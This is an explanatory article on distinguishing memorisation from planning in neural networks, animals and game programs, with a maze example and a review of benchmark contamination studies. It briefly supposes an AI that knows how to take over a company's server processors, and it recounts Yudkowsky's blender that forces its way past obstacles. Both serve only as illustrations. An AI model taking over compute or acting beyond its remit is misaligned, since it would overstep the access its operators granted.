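# Memorisation and planning in learned systems: how to tell which one produces a behaviour

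## What memorisation and planning mean, and what lies between them

Memorisation and planning are two ways a learned system, such as a neural network, an animal or a game-playing program, can arrive at a successful action. A system memorises when it produces a behaviour from stored responses or patterns, without working out the consequences at the time. It plans when it chooses its current action by predicting and comparing the outcomes of possible future actions. The full term is decision-time planning, because a system can also predict outcomes in advance and store the results.

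Memorisation and planning often produce the same behaviour. A delivery robot that drives from depot to shop without a mistake may be replaying a stored route or computing a new one each morning, and someone who watches it only on ordinary days cannot tell which. If a road on the route closes, a robot replaying a stored route will fail, while one that computes its route may find another way. Telling the two apart is mostly of interest when an observer has seen a system succeed in some situations and wants to know what it will do in others.

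### The range between the two ends

Many systems fit neither description neatly. Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott, who both write about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), discussed the middle ground in an unfinished online dialogue. Gillen describes a range of algorithms, from a program that repeats an exact memorised sequence of actions to one that chooses every action on the spot, by reasoning backward from the desired outcome to the action most likely to bring it about. Systems further from pure replay store higher-level patterns in their action sequences, so they can deal with newer situations as long as these resemble their training in some more abstract way. We can call the whole span the memoriser–planner range.

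One way to plan is to reason backward. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an article on a wiki about AI alignment, describes the standard form as starting from an outcome, asking which intermediate events would probably cause it, and repeating the question until the chain reaches something the system can do now. A chess program also plans, but it usually works forward from its possible moves to the positions they lead to.

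### One maze, four methods

A small maze can illustrate the range between memorisation and planning. The maze is a five-by-five grid, with each square labelled by column (from the left) and row (from the bottom). A robot starts at (1,3), halfway up the left edge, and its goal is (5,3), directly opposite. Walls fill the centre square, (3,3), and two squares in the top row, (2,5) and (4,5). The robot has four buttons, for up, down, left and right. The shortest route takes six moves, since the robot has to go round the centre. Here are four ways to produce this route.

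- A stored route: right, up, right, right, right, down.
- A move table, which lists the best button to press from each open square for this one goal.
- A compass rule: step toward the goal's column, then toward its row, and sidestep any wall in the way, trying up before down.
- A map search: a record of where the walls are and what each button does, plus a procedure that looks for a route whenever the robot has to move.

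The search can run backward from the goal, (5,3), grouping open squares by how many moves away they are. Three squares are one move away, four are two moves away, and the next four groups contain three, four, four and three squares. The start is in the last group, six moves away. The robot then presses any button that takes it to a square fewer moves from the goal.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from reward, has names for these parts. A policy is whatever maps a situation to an action. The move table is a simple policy, but a policy can also contain a search, so a system that has a policy may or may not be planning. A world model is information about how actions change the environment, in a form the system can use to predict outcomes. In the maze, it is the map and the effects of the buttons. Search means using such a model to examine possible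 courses of action.

A value estimate is a number for how much reward a system can expect from a situation onward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as the expected sum of future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ is a discount between 0 and 1. The best achievable values satisfy Bellman's equation, which for a world without chance reads

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γV(s′) ]

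where R is the immediate reward for action a in situation s, and s′ is the situation that follows. If each move costs one point and γ is 1, the robot's starting square is worth −6 and the best neighbouring squares are worth −5. The equation also explains why good stored values can stand in for a deep search: with exact values for every square, the robot needs to look only one move ahead.

The robot still needs to look one move ahead, because a list of values for squares does not show which button leads to which square. Murphy therefore distinguishes it from a Q function, which assigns a value to each pair of situation and action. With a Q function, the robot can simply press the button with the highest value. This is model-free learning, in which the system learns which actions earn reward without predicting their effects, whereas a model-based system chooses actions by predicting what they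 will do. Murphy notes that a planner can learn its world model before anyone has specified a reward and then use it to pursue any reward, but it takes much longer to choose each action.

### What breaks each method

All four methods solve the original maze, but four changes to the task can distinguish them. The first moves the start to the bottom-left corner, (1,1). The second moves the goal to the top-right corner, (5,5). The third moves the two walls in the top row to (2,2) and (2,4), where they and the centre wall make the square (2,3) a dead end. The fourth swaps the left and right buttons.

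| Change | Stored route | Move table | Compass rule | Map search | Fact the search needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved start | Fails | Works | Works | Works | The robot's present square |
| Moved goal | Fails | Fails | Works, given the goal's new position | Works | The goal's new position |
| Dead end | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works | Where the walls are now |
| Swapped controls | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works | What each button now does |

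The stored route and the compass rule fail in different ways. With swapped controls, the stored route makes the robot push against the left edge four times, go up one square and come back down, so it ends where it began. In the dead end, the compass rule moves the robot into (2,3), which has walls ahead and on both sides. The robot backs out and the rule sends it in again, in an endless loop. The search finds a way round the dead end in eight moves.

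The last column matters as much as the one before it. A search over an out-of-date map sends the robot into a wall just as the move table does, so "works" always means "works once the map is right". The two differ in how they can be corrected. When the goal moves, a programmer has to rewrite the move table square by square, whereas the search needs only the goal's new position to work out the new moves.

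Madani, Burns and colleagues (2026), in *When Remembering and Planning are Worth it*, ran a larger contest of the same type. Their simulated forager makes a daily trip to food across a 15 by 15 grid and can see only the squares next to it. Barriers fill 30% of the grid, about a tenth of them change place each day, and 2% of moves go astray. One agent follows a smell that indicates which moves bring it closer to the food. Another repeats the last action it took at each location the day before. A third builds a map from memory and plans over it with A*, a search method that tries the most promising routes first. When stuck, each agent visits the squares it has visited least that day.

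The planner averaged 80 steps per trip, the smell-follower 99 and the path-repeater 209; an agent with perfect knowledge would need 15.5. With the barriers fixed and every move reliable, the planner took 18 steps, the path-repeater 39 and the smell-follower 70, so repeating a path beat following a flexible rule as long as nothing moved. The path-repeater did worst when the food moved, averaging over 200 steps, while the planner got down to about 35 when the food alternated between two corners.

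Madani and colleagues also tried a model-free neural network. On an empty grid, it eventually learned a good path, taking about 20 steps per trip after 200 days. With barriers on a tenth of the squares, its learning became unstable, and on some grids a single day's trip took tens of thousands of steps.

### The cost of storing every answer

The obvious reply on behalf of the move table is to make it bigger. Suppose it has to cover every 5 by 5 maze with three walls. There are 25 possible starts and 24 remaining goals, which makes 600 pairs. For each pair, the three walls can go in any of the other 23 squares, which gives 23 × 22 × 21 ÷ 6 = 1,771 layouts. The complete table therefore has 600 × 1,771 = 1,062,600 entries, a few of which read "no route". A search that keeps a note of the squares it has already reached visits at most the 22 open ones. (Without that note it could go through 4,096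 different six-button sequences.)

More walls widen the gap. With six, the table grows 57-fold, to 60,568,200 entries, and the search has only 19 open squares to visit.

A system can store the answers more compactly. Rotating or reflecting a maze does not change the problem, so a table that exploits symmetry needs only about 133,000 entries for the three-wall mazes. The compass rule fits in one sentence and handles a large share of these mazes, but it gets stuck in pockets. The symmetry table and the compass rule are both more abstract stored patterns, and they belong in the middle of Gillen's range.

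The count shows why memorising every situation comes to require so much storage, but it is weak evidence about any particular system. A network that solves thousands of unfamiliar mazes may have learned a compact rule, or it may have room for the whole table. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by present standards, has 124 million parameters, more than a hundred for each entry in the three-wall table. Limited storage rules out a lookup table only where there are far more possible situations than the system could store, as in chess or open-ended conversation.

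### A behavioural mark of planning

A system's behaviour might show whether it is planning, even if the size of its task does not. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of AI, suggests how in *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI Goals* (2023), a conversation with the blogger Scott Alexander. He says that a blender can be very good at blending apples without giving us any reason to think it has the goal of blending them. He then describes a blender that spits out the oranges someone has put in it, pushes itself off the counter, sticks wires into a socket to burn open the door between it and the fruit, grabs some apples and blends them. If it did this more than once, in different houses, Yudkowsky would suspect that something in it was choosing actions for their consequences, because it reached "highly similar destinations from different starting points" in a way that would otherwise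 be improbable.

The word "improbable" matters most here, because varied starting points are poor evidence of planning if a stored response or a simple physical tendency already covers them. The move table reaches (5,3) from all 21 other open squares without predicting anything, and a marble released anywhere on the rim of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. The blender example is convincing because nobody would expect a kitchen appliance to have a stored response for a locked fruit cupboard, let alone for several different ones.

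Gillen adds that, to credit a system with planning that survives new obstacles, an observer has to see it overcome a varied set of them and know enough about its history to rule out that it is repeating something it did before. The same behaviour can be strong evidence of planning in one system and very weak evidence in another that has practised it.

### One system at several places

MacDermott points out that a system need not sit at a single place on the range between memorisation and planning. It might choose its chess moves by explicit look-ahead and its jokes by repeating ones it has heard, without regard to their effect on the listener. Studying its chess would then reveal very little about how it chooses jokes.

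A single chess or Go move can combine memorisation and planning. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, searches through possible continuations. Murphy explains that a trained network guides this search by suggesting which moves to consider and estimating the value of the positions where the search stops. This limits both the breadth and the depth of the planning.

A system can also switch methods partway through a task. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of GPT-2 small to predict the next valid step in written records of random walks over a 4 by 4 grid whose squares had arbitrary two-letter names. After two or three steps of a walk, the network was right every time, with a strong bias toward reversing the last move, which is always valid. Around the eleventh step, accuracy fell to 71%. Beyond thirty steps, it was back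 above 96%, the bias had almost gone, and the network was using an internal map of the grid. An investigator who tested only short walks would not have found this map.

MacDermott's other qualification is that breadth of knowledge and breadth of planning can probably vary independently. A system could understand very well how someone might take over the processors on a company's server and never consider doing so for its own task, because that knowledge lies outside the domain in which it plans. In the maze, a robot could have a perfect map, answer any question about it, and still follow the stored route. Gillen accepts the distinction for less capable systems but expects it to fade as capabilities become more general, because planning often involves finding whatever knowledge the plan lacks.

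### Competence, generalisation and planning

Discussions of these systems often conflate competence, generalisation and planning. Competence is success at a task, and generalisation is success on cases that were not in the training data. Both describe results, whereas planning is a method of getting them. Each of the three can occur without the others.

Baumgartner and colleagues report a clear case of competence that does not generalise. They trained a second network on what looks like a planning task. Given a walk that visits all 16 squares exactly once, it had to write out the shortest route between two of them. It scored 100% on walks of that form but zero on walks of any other length, and on a 5 by 5 grid it found only 3.6% of the straight routes from one edge to the opposite one. The network trained on random walks, with no goal to reach, predicted next steps on 5 by 5 grids with 98.3%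 accuracy. Naming a valid next step is much easier than finding a shortest route, so the two scores can't be used to rank the networks. But the results show that training on a planning task need not produce a planner, and that a network can acquire a map that transfers to larger grids without using it to choose a route.

A rule can generalise without a world model. One example is to get through a maze by keeping one hand on the wall. If the robot starts at (1,3) in the dead-end maze, facing up with its left hand on the outer wall, this rule takes it round the edge of the grid to the goal in eight moves, the length of the shortest route. The rule involves no prediction, and it would work as well in many mazes that were new to the robot. In the original maze, however, it takes twelve moves where six are enough, because it follows the wall into every recess. A network that had learned such a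 rule would escape some dead ends that trap the compass rule, so escaping a dead end does not prove that a network is planning.

An agent can also plan and still perform poorly. The mapping agent that Madani and colleagues built tracks its position by counting its own moves, so its map becomes less accurate each time it slips. When slips became frequent enough, an agent that followed its nose and wandered at random when blocked did better.

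Even for strong models, a high score does not show how the model solved a task or where its method fails. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 96% of a set of mazes presented as images, GPT-5.4 91% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79%. A person can trace such a path by eye in seconds, but the models turned the picture into a grid of text and worked through possible paths in writing, using thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The paper contrasts this with human spatial planning, which is fair as a claim about vision. However, writing out candidate paths to see where they lead is still planning in the sense defined above, even if it is slow. It also fails in a characteristic way, as the models gave up when a path was too long to write out within their token budget. It is disputed whether success at much harder tasks would reveal more about a model's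 method.

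## Why built-in versus learned is a different question

A behaviour's origin is an unreliable guide to whether it is memorised or planned. People tend to assume that behaviour supplied by evolution or a programmer is a fixed routine, while learned behaviour is flexible. About machines, some people assume the reverse, that a network has merely memorised whatever it got from its training data and only a program with a hand-written search procedure really plans.

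A capacity is built-in if evolution or a programmer provided it before the system's own learning began. Whether it is built-in or learned depends on its history. Memorisation and planning are ways of choosing an action at the time of acting, and either can be built-in or learned.

| | Stored | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in | A chess endgame table; a fixed action pattern | The tree search in AlphaGo |
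| Learned | A recited text; an overlearned habit | A network that comes to plan although nobody programmed a planner into it |

A chess endgame table lists the outcome, with best play, of every position that has only a few pieces left. Programmers produce it by working backward from every possible checkmate, and a chess program looks up the answer during a game. If the table lists outcomes but not moves, the program must also look one move ahead, as the robot in the maze did with its list of values. All the deeper search happened before the game began. This is an example of amortisation, which means doing heavy computation in advance and storing the result, so that there is less to do at decision time.

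The closest parallel to memorised behaviour in animals is a fixed action pattern, a sequence of movements that runs to completion once a stimulus triggers it. A reflex, such as blinking at a puff of air, is a simpler case.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, has a built-in planner. Its programmers wrote the tree search, which looks through possible moves and replies, but the networks that guide the search were trained, as AlphaZero's were. Much of the knowledge the planner used was therefore learned. The planner also did not make AlphaGo versatile. The philosopher of science Marta Halina notes in *Kinds of Intelligence* that AlphaGo could not transfer its skill to chess, or even to a non-standard game of Go.

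Learned, stored behaviour is familiar from everyday life. A child can recite a poem in a language she doesn't understand, and a driver who has changed jobs may set off for the old office. (Experiments on rats, which come later, separate habits like this from actions aimed at a goal.)

The remaining combination is learned planning. People who learn chess, for example, can then look several moves ahead. A neural network may also learn to plan without any search procedure in its code, and researchers have found signs of this in a network that learned to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

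### Dennett's creatures and the Standard View

Halina argues against what she calls the Standard View of animal minds. On this view, some animals are intelligent, meaning that they achieve their goals flexibly in a wide range of situations, and they do so through imagination, causal reasoning and planning. Other animals rely on innate programs or on associative learning, in which an animal links a stimulus or an action with an outcome, as a rat does when it learns that pressing a lever delivers food. These animals' behaviour may look clever, but it breaks down when circumstances change.

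The philosopher Daniel Dennett's classification of creatures fits this picture. A Darwinian creature acts on programs that evolved by natural selection and that it cannot revise. A Skinnerian creature, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, tries actions and repeats the ones that bring rewards. A Popperian creature, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, first tests possible actions in an internal model of the world, so it can reject the worst ones without being harmed by them. The types are nested, so a Popperian creature also has innate programs and learns by trial and error.

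Popperian creatures are planners, and Skinnerian ones are roughly model-free learners, in reinforcement learning terms. But the classification mixes two questions. Darwinian and Skinnerian creatures differ in where their behaviour comes from, while Popperian creatures differ from both in how they choose an action. An animal could be Popperian because it learned to plan or because it was born with the ability.

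Under the Standard View, researchers are also supposed to rule out instinct and association before they call an animal intelligent. They usually do this by making a small change to the animal's surroundings and watching whether the behaviour fails. Halina objects that this test works only if instinct and association are rigid.

### Flexible instincts and flexible associations

One of Halina's main examples is imprinting, in which newly hatched chicks learn to follow their mother. Dennett regarded this as a bag of simple tricks, because a chick that doesn't see its mother soon after hatching will follow any large moving object. Halina replies that chicks hatch with a bias toward things that move like animals and have face-like features, and learn the rest from experience. The bias has to be loose, because hens vary in appearance. After imprinting, a chick recognises its mother from new angles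 and against new backgrounds.

Halina describes an experiment by Martinho and Kacelnik in which ducklings, an hour after hatching, saw pairs of objects that either matched or differed in shape or colour. When the ducklings later saw new objects, they preferred pairs with the relation they had seen first, "same" or "different".

Other supposedly fixed behaviours also change with experience. Birds use several kinds of learning to build nests, including learning from other birds, according to a review of almost 150 years of research. Spiders adjust their webs based on their recent success at catching prey. Mice have a dedicated brain circuit for attacking, but whether a mouse attacks depends on its experience and on what it stands to gain or lose.

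Halina makes a similar argument about association. The word covers many possible mechanisms, and the psychologist Daniel Hanus observes that associative models are now so diverse that one of them could simulate nearly any finding. People also fall back on simple rules when they presumably know better. In the trap-tube task, an animal has to get food out of a transparent tube without dropping it into a trap. Adult humans understand that unsupported objects fall, yet their results on this task looked more like rule-following than causal reasoning.

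This is convincing evidence that innate or associative behaviour need not be rigid. It is much weaker evidence that these animals plan, but Halina's argument does not require that they do. A duckling can recognise "same" in a new pair of objects without predicting what will happen if it follows them, and the compass rule in the maze was fairly flexible too.

Association is harder to classify. A link between pressing a lever and getting food records what the action leads to, so it could form part of a world model. But a rat's lever-pressing can be called "associative" whether the rat uses that link to predict the food or presses only because pressing was rewarded in the past.

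### The digger wasp

Writers on the mind have often used the digger wasp *Sphex* as an example of rigid instinct. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in alone and comes out to fetch it. In 1879 the French naturalist Henri Fabre reported that when he moved the cricket a few inches while the wasp was inside, she dragged it back to the entrance and went in alone again. Fabre did this forty times with one wasp, and she never took the cricket straight in. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later coined the word "sphexish" for such mechanical behaviour, and Dennett used the story in his books for thirty years.

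Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its sources and found that its retellers had left out the contrary results. Fabre tested a second colony of the same species, where the wasps took the cricket straight in after a few trials. At another site, the wasp checked the burrow again every time. Fabre decided that the adaptable wasps were exceptions. Two American entomologists, George and Elizabeth Peckham, then tested a related species, and their wasp stopped rechecking the burrow after four to seven repetitions.

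*The Science of Life*, a popular book from 1931, gave Fabre's and the Peckhams' results in the same paragraph. Keijzer identifies it as the likely source for the engineer Dean Wooldridge, who retold the story in 1963 and kept the forty trials but left out the Peckhams and Fabre's name. Cognitive scientists then copied Wooldridge's version.

The most systematic test in Keijzer's history is Jane Brockmann's, from 1985. She moved the prey of each of 31 wasps up to fifteen times, to a different position each time. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten stopped repeating it and took the prey in, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. Researchers who studied other digger wasps counted from three or four to twenty repetitions before the wasp changed its behaviour.

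The repeated visit may also be useful. Some wasps turn round inside the burrow to come out head first and grab the prey. Brockmann adds that prey can easily get stuck in the burrow, so she considers the repositioning and re-entering an adaptation.

So the experiments don't support the usual moral, but they don't show that the wasps plan either. A stored routine would also break the loop if its trigger weakened with repetition, and a wasp that did plan might keep going in because she needed the space to turn. The number of repetitions is therefore poor evidence about her method, and what she does instead of repeating the routine is more informative. Walter Teschner watched a wasp on a steep slope fail six times to grab her caterpillar quickly enough after turning round. On the seventh attempt she gripped it by the middle, dragged it above the hole and held it back with her legs while she turned.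 A single observation can't exclude luck, but this is closer to the evidence an investigator would want.

### The displaced desert ant

A desert ant looks for food hundreds of metres from its nest and then runs straight home. If someone moves the ant and its food before it heads back, it runs the direction and distance that would have taken it home from the old place, then searches for the nest where it ends up. Halina reports this as another stock example of rigid behaviour.

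The ant's method is called path integration. The ant keeps a running total of its movements, and the way home is the reverse of that total:

h = −(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

Here each d is the length and direction of one leg of the outward journey. Suppose the ant walks 50 metres east, 60 north and 30 east. It is now 80 metres east and 60 north of the nest, so the nest is 100 metres away to the south-west. If an experimenter then carries the ant 40 metres east, the total does not change, so the ant runs the same 100 metres and ends up 40 metres east of its nest.

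The ant's direct way home can cross ground it has never walked on, so the ant cannot be replaying a stored route. A table of answers for every outward journey would also be absurdly large, since even a journey of twenty equal legs, each in one of eight directions, can go in 8²⁰ ways, more than a billion billion. Halina quotes the psychologist C. Randy Gallistel, who objects to lookup-table models of this skill for the same reason.

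So the ant computes a new answer each time, using a method that is apparently built in. This method need not be planning, because path integration does not compare possible actions. In that respect it resembles the compass rule more than the map search.

The displaced ant's failure is not much evidence about its method either. The ant is wrong about where it is, because being carried adds nothing to its total. A planner with the same mistaken information would fail too, like the maze robot with an out-of-date map. Before investigators blame a system's method for such a failure, they should check that the system had the information it needed.

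### Jumping spiders and detours

The strongest animal evidence for built-in planning comes from *Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders. *Portia* has exceptionally sharp eyesight for its size. In the wild, it often takes a detour to reach its prey, sometimes moving away from it first.

Tarsitano and Jackson (1997) tested whether spider-eating jumping spiders can tell in advance which detour leads to prey, in *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes*. They put each jumping spider on a platform 25 centimetres high, from which it could see two raised tracks of bent metal rod. A dead spider hung at the end of one track as a lure. The jumping spider could not see the lure once it left the platform, so it had to choose a track from memory. The twelve set-ups consisted of three layouts and their mirror images, each with the lure on either track. In some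 set-ups, the jumping spider had to walk away from the lure, or past the foot of the wrong track, to reach the right one.

Tarsitano and Jackson tested 624 laboratory-reared spiders, once each. Many never chose a track, but those that did usually picked the correct one. The preference was statistically significant in five of the six layouts. In the sixth, very few spiders chose a track when the lure was on one of the two tracks. Spiders on the wrong track were also more likely to turn back. Almost half of them did so at the top of the first pole, although spiders could not see the lure from there on either track. Tarsitano and Jackson could not explain how the spiders detected the mistake.

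Hill's *Orientation by Jumping Spiders of the Genus Phidippus* gave an earlier and simpler account. Hill's spiders headed for a visible part of a plant that might give access to the prey, while remembering where the prey was. This account works less well when the correct track starts on the far side of the platform from the lure. Tarsitano and Jackson also compared clockwise with anticlockwise routes, and forward with reversed routes, and found no simple rule that predicted when the spiders would attempt a detour.

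Later experiments blocked shortcuts with water, which the spiders dislike. Cross and Jackson (2016), in *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators*, found that all 15 species they tested chose the correct walkway more often than the wrong one. Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020), in *Arthropod Intelligence?*, describe a version in which the experimenters removed the lures once the spider had left its tower, and 251 spiders chose the correct walkway while 15 chose the wrong one.

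A spider with a general liking for walkways might still do well if it also remembered which one had prey near it. Cross and Jackson's *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary* varied whether the spider needed a detour. There was always one indirect walkway to the prey, and in half the trials there was also a direct causeway across the water. With the causeway, 49 of 60 spiders took it. Without it, 38 of 60 took the walkway, and the other 22 went to the edge where the causeway would have started. When the display held pieces of leaf instead of prey, none of 49 spiders took the walkway. The spiders were clearly responding to both the prey and the available routes, but more than a third went the wrong way when only the detour was open.

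These designs rule out both an inherited and a learned route, because neither the spiders nor their ancestors had met these tracks before. They do not rule out a fairly simple method of choosing, in which a spider follows the track with its gaze from the prey back to the ground and then walks to that spot. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* quotes a description that would fit this method, saying that *Portia* "plans the initial stage of its detour by scanning the possible route". The method would be a backward search like the one in the maze, but with the layout in full view, and the spider would have to remember only where to start.

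Some evidence suggests that *Portia* remembers more than that. Cross and colleagues report experiments in which the number of prey changed while the spider was on its way and could not see them. The spider was less likely to finish the detour if one prey had become two, but not if three had become six.

*Portia* also learns by trial and error. In another experiment, spiders on an island in a tray of water could leave by swimming or by leaping. The experimenters made waves that helped a spider across if it used one method and pushed it back if it used the other. Spiders that got across usually repeated their method, and those that failed usually switched. The same animal can therefore plan, at least in a limited way, and learn from the results of its actions, which is another reason not to assign a whole species to one type of creature.

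### What "innate" means

Cross and colleagues call *Portia*'s abilities innate because the spiders had no training and no experience with the apparatus. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the spiders had spent their lives walking about and catching prey and may have learned a lot about space from doing so.

Mameli and Bateson, whose work Halina discusses, argue that people use "innate" for several properties at once, such as "not learned", "genetically encoded" and "inflexible", and that these do not reliably go together. For example, the disease phenylketonuria has a genetic cause, but a special diet from birth prevents most of the brain damage. Inferring from the genetic cause that the damage was unavoidable would therefore be a harmful mistake.

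The philosopher Richard Samuels proposes that a psychological trait is innate if psychology cannot explain how it was acquired and biology has to. That definition would count knowledge of Latin as innate if a pill produced it, so Samuels adds that the trait must arise in the normal course of development. Paul Griffiths, another philosopher, would rather drop the word "innate" because it conflates being typical of a species, being part of its design and being hard to change. He thinks researchers should say which of these they mean.

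"Built-in", as defined above, is a narrower term. It covers when a capacity appeared and what put it there, but not how flexible it is. In animals, the line between built-in and learned is still blurred, because development and experience interact from the beginning. The line is usually clearer in software, where programmers write the code and training sets the network's parameters.

Alexander and Yudkowsky discuss the complication that evolution and childhood are separate learning processes with different methods, whereas an AI system's training does the work of both. A finished network may not change while people use it, but its abilities are still learned rather than built in, because they came from its training.

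A response to the environment can require more built-in structure than a fixed trait, as Yudkowsky's example of a fur coat shows. Some animals grow thicker fur in cold weather. The information about how to grow the coat does not come from the weather, and another species would not necessarily do the same in the cold. The animal needs everything required to grow thick fur, plus a way to sense cold and a link from that sensor to fur growth. An animal that grew thick fur regardless of the weather would need neither the sensor nor the link.

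Yudkowsky applies this to morality, arguing that children become kind in response to their upbringing because humans have built-in parts for it, which a machine raised the same way would lack. The fur coat also supports the more modest conclusion that a behaviour may depend on experience and still have a lot of built-in structure behind it, which could be as simple as a switch or as elaborate as a planner.

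### Could human planning be a set of learned patterns?

People are the usual example of planners, but according to one proposal, human long-term planning is a collection of separate behaviours that people pick up from each other. A teenager may look at colleges because that is what people do at the end of school, without having compared the lives that different choices would lead to. Someone who orders a cake a week ahead has learned that one can do this. Such behaviours look purposeful because cultures have kept and spread the ones that worked. The proposal applies only to long-term behaviour, and people may still have quite general skills for dealing with their immediate surroundings.

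If a cake arrives a week after someone orders it, it is hard to see how such a delayed reward could have strengthened the act of ordering. Imitation would solve this problem, since nobody would have to discover on their own that ordering leads to cake.

But a planner does not need past rewards to make the connection. Someone who has never ordered a cake can hear that orders take a week, add that fact to their world model, and use it. The evidence for the proposal is also largely introspective, and people are not very reliable judges of why they do things.

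A deeper problem with the proposal is that learning something from others does not make it a stored response. A teacher can show a pupil how to list the options, imagine what each would lead to and pick the best. The pupil has then learned planning as a social practice. The proposal needs to show that people go through these steps without their predictions affecting what they do. It is probably right about much of ordinary life, in which people follow a conventional path and would struggle to say what else they considered. It has more difficulty with cases where no conventional path is available and someone works out a new one, as engineers had to do repeatedly to put people on the Moon.

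### What origin does tell us

The origin of a capacity is still useful evidence, because it limits what a system could have stored. For built-in capacities in animals, the limit is the size of the genome. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck. A large brain has far more connections than its genome could list one by one, so the genome has to contain compact wiring rules instead.

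Yudkowsky gives his own rough estimate in the conversation with Alexander. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs, each of which holds two bits, for a total of 750 megabytes. He supposes that 90% of this is junk and that 10% of the rest describes the brain's wiring. This leaves 7.5 megabytes for a brain with 100 trillion synapses, or one bit for about every 1.7 million synapses. The two percentages are guesses, but the conclusion does not depend on them. Even if the whole genome described the brain, there would be only one bit for about every 17,000 synapses.

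Each entry in the maze's move table is one of four buttons or "no route", which fits in three bits. The table for all three-wall mazes would take up about 0.4 megabytes, a small fraction of Yudkowsky's 7.5 megabytes. The table for six walls would need about 23 megabytes, which is too large to fit. An animal could face vastly more situations than either table covers, so evolution cannot have supplied a separate answer for each.

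This limit counts against a large built-in lookup table, but it isn't evidence for a planner, because fixed action patterns, path integration and rules for imprinting are all compact. In small animals the limit may not apply. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and a few thousand connections, and its genome has more than enough room to encode a full list of them.

In a 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that the bottleneck also forces each person to work out afresh what their parents already knew about the world, and that people would be much worse at new tasks if the bottleneck had been looser. Yudkowsky agreed, and contrasted how natural selection built humans with GPT-3, a 2020 language model that he described as an interaction between "tons and tons of memorized shallow patterns". At two bytes each, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters occupy 350 gigabytes,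 more than 46,000 times Yudkowsky's figure for the brain's wiring instructions.

The comparison is suggestive, but it matches a network at the end of its training with a person at the start of theirs. An adult brain also contains far more than 7.5 megabytes, as Yudkowsky points out, and most of that comes from experience. People can memorise whole books. A small genome limits what evolution can store, but it doesn't stop an animal from memorising things during its life.

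For learned capacities, the most useful evidence is what the system encountered during training. If it encountered nothing similar to the problem, it is much less likely to be copying, though a more abstract stored pattern may still produce the behaviour. Researchers working with *Portia* spiders could be fairly sure what the spiders had encountered, because they had bred them in the laboratory and used each one only once. The training data of a large language model is much harder to check.

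## Finding out what the system has already seen

An investigator has to find out what a system has already seen before judging its behaviour, because one system can recall an answer that another works out. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) discusses a model whose training text includes the question "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" and its 31-digit answer. If the model later answers correctly, it may be repeating the digits or doing the multiplication.

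A model may already have seen a whole benchmark, a standard set of test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave language models only the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a public set of 500 competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote out the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, neither model reproduced the missing text of any problem. A correct answer on MATH-500 is therefore much weaker evidence of reasoning from Qwen than from Llama.

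Shao and colleagues found that Qwen's score on MATH-500 rose even when further training rewarded its answers at random. Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in the training data, may also explain this result. Wu and colleagues repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, where only correct rewards brought steady gains. They conclude that random rewards had merely helped Qwen retrieve stored answers. The comparison is imperfect because long arithmetic problems differ from the competition problems in MATH-500 in more than their novelty.

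### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test items. This requires access to the data, which most developers keep secret. The usual search for matching strings of words also misses reworded items.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for reworded copies of test items in the public training data of the language model Olmo 3. They counted a training item as a copy if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. They searched only 1% of the data from the first and largest stage of training, plus everything from the later stages, and still found copies of 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, and of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these copies.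 The data also contained word-for-word copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Olmo's developers had reported a score.

If the training data are secret, an investigator can search the web for the test questions instead. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) searched for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. For 13.8% of them, they found much of the wording together with the correct answer. This shows that a developer could have collected those questions, but not that any particular model trained on them.

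A copy of a test in the training data does not always affect the score. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small language models on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of a test set of 5,000 mathematics problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies their scores rose sharply, but the gain vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so 100 is not a safe limit for the models people use today.

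### Asking the model to complete a test item

Anyone who can query a model can hide part of a test item and ask for the missing part, as Wu and colleagues did. But a model can sometimes guess the missing part without having seen the item.

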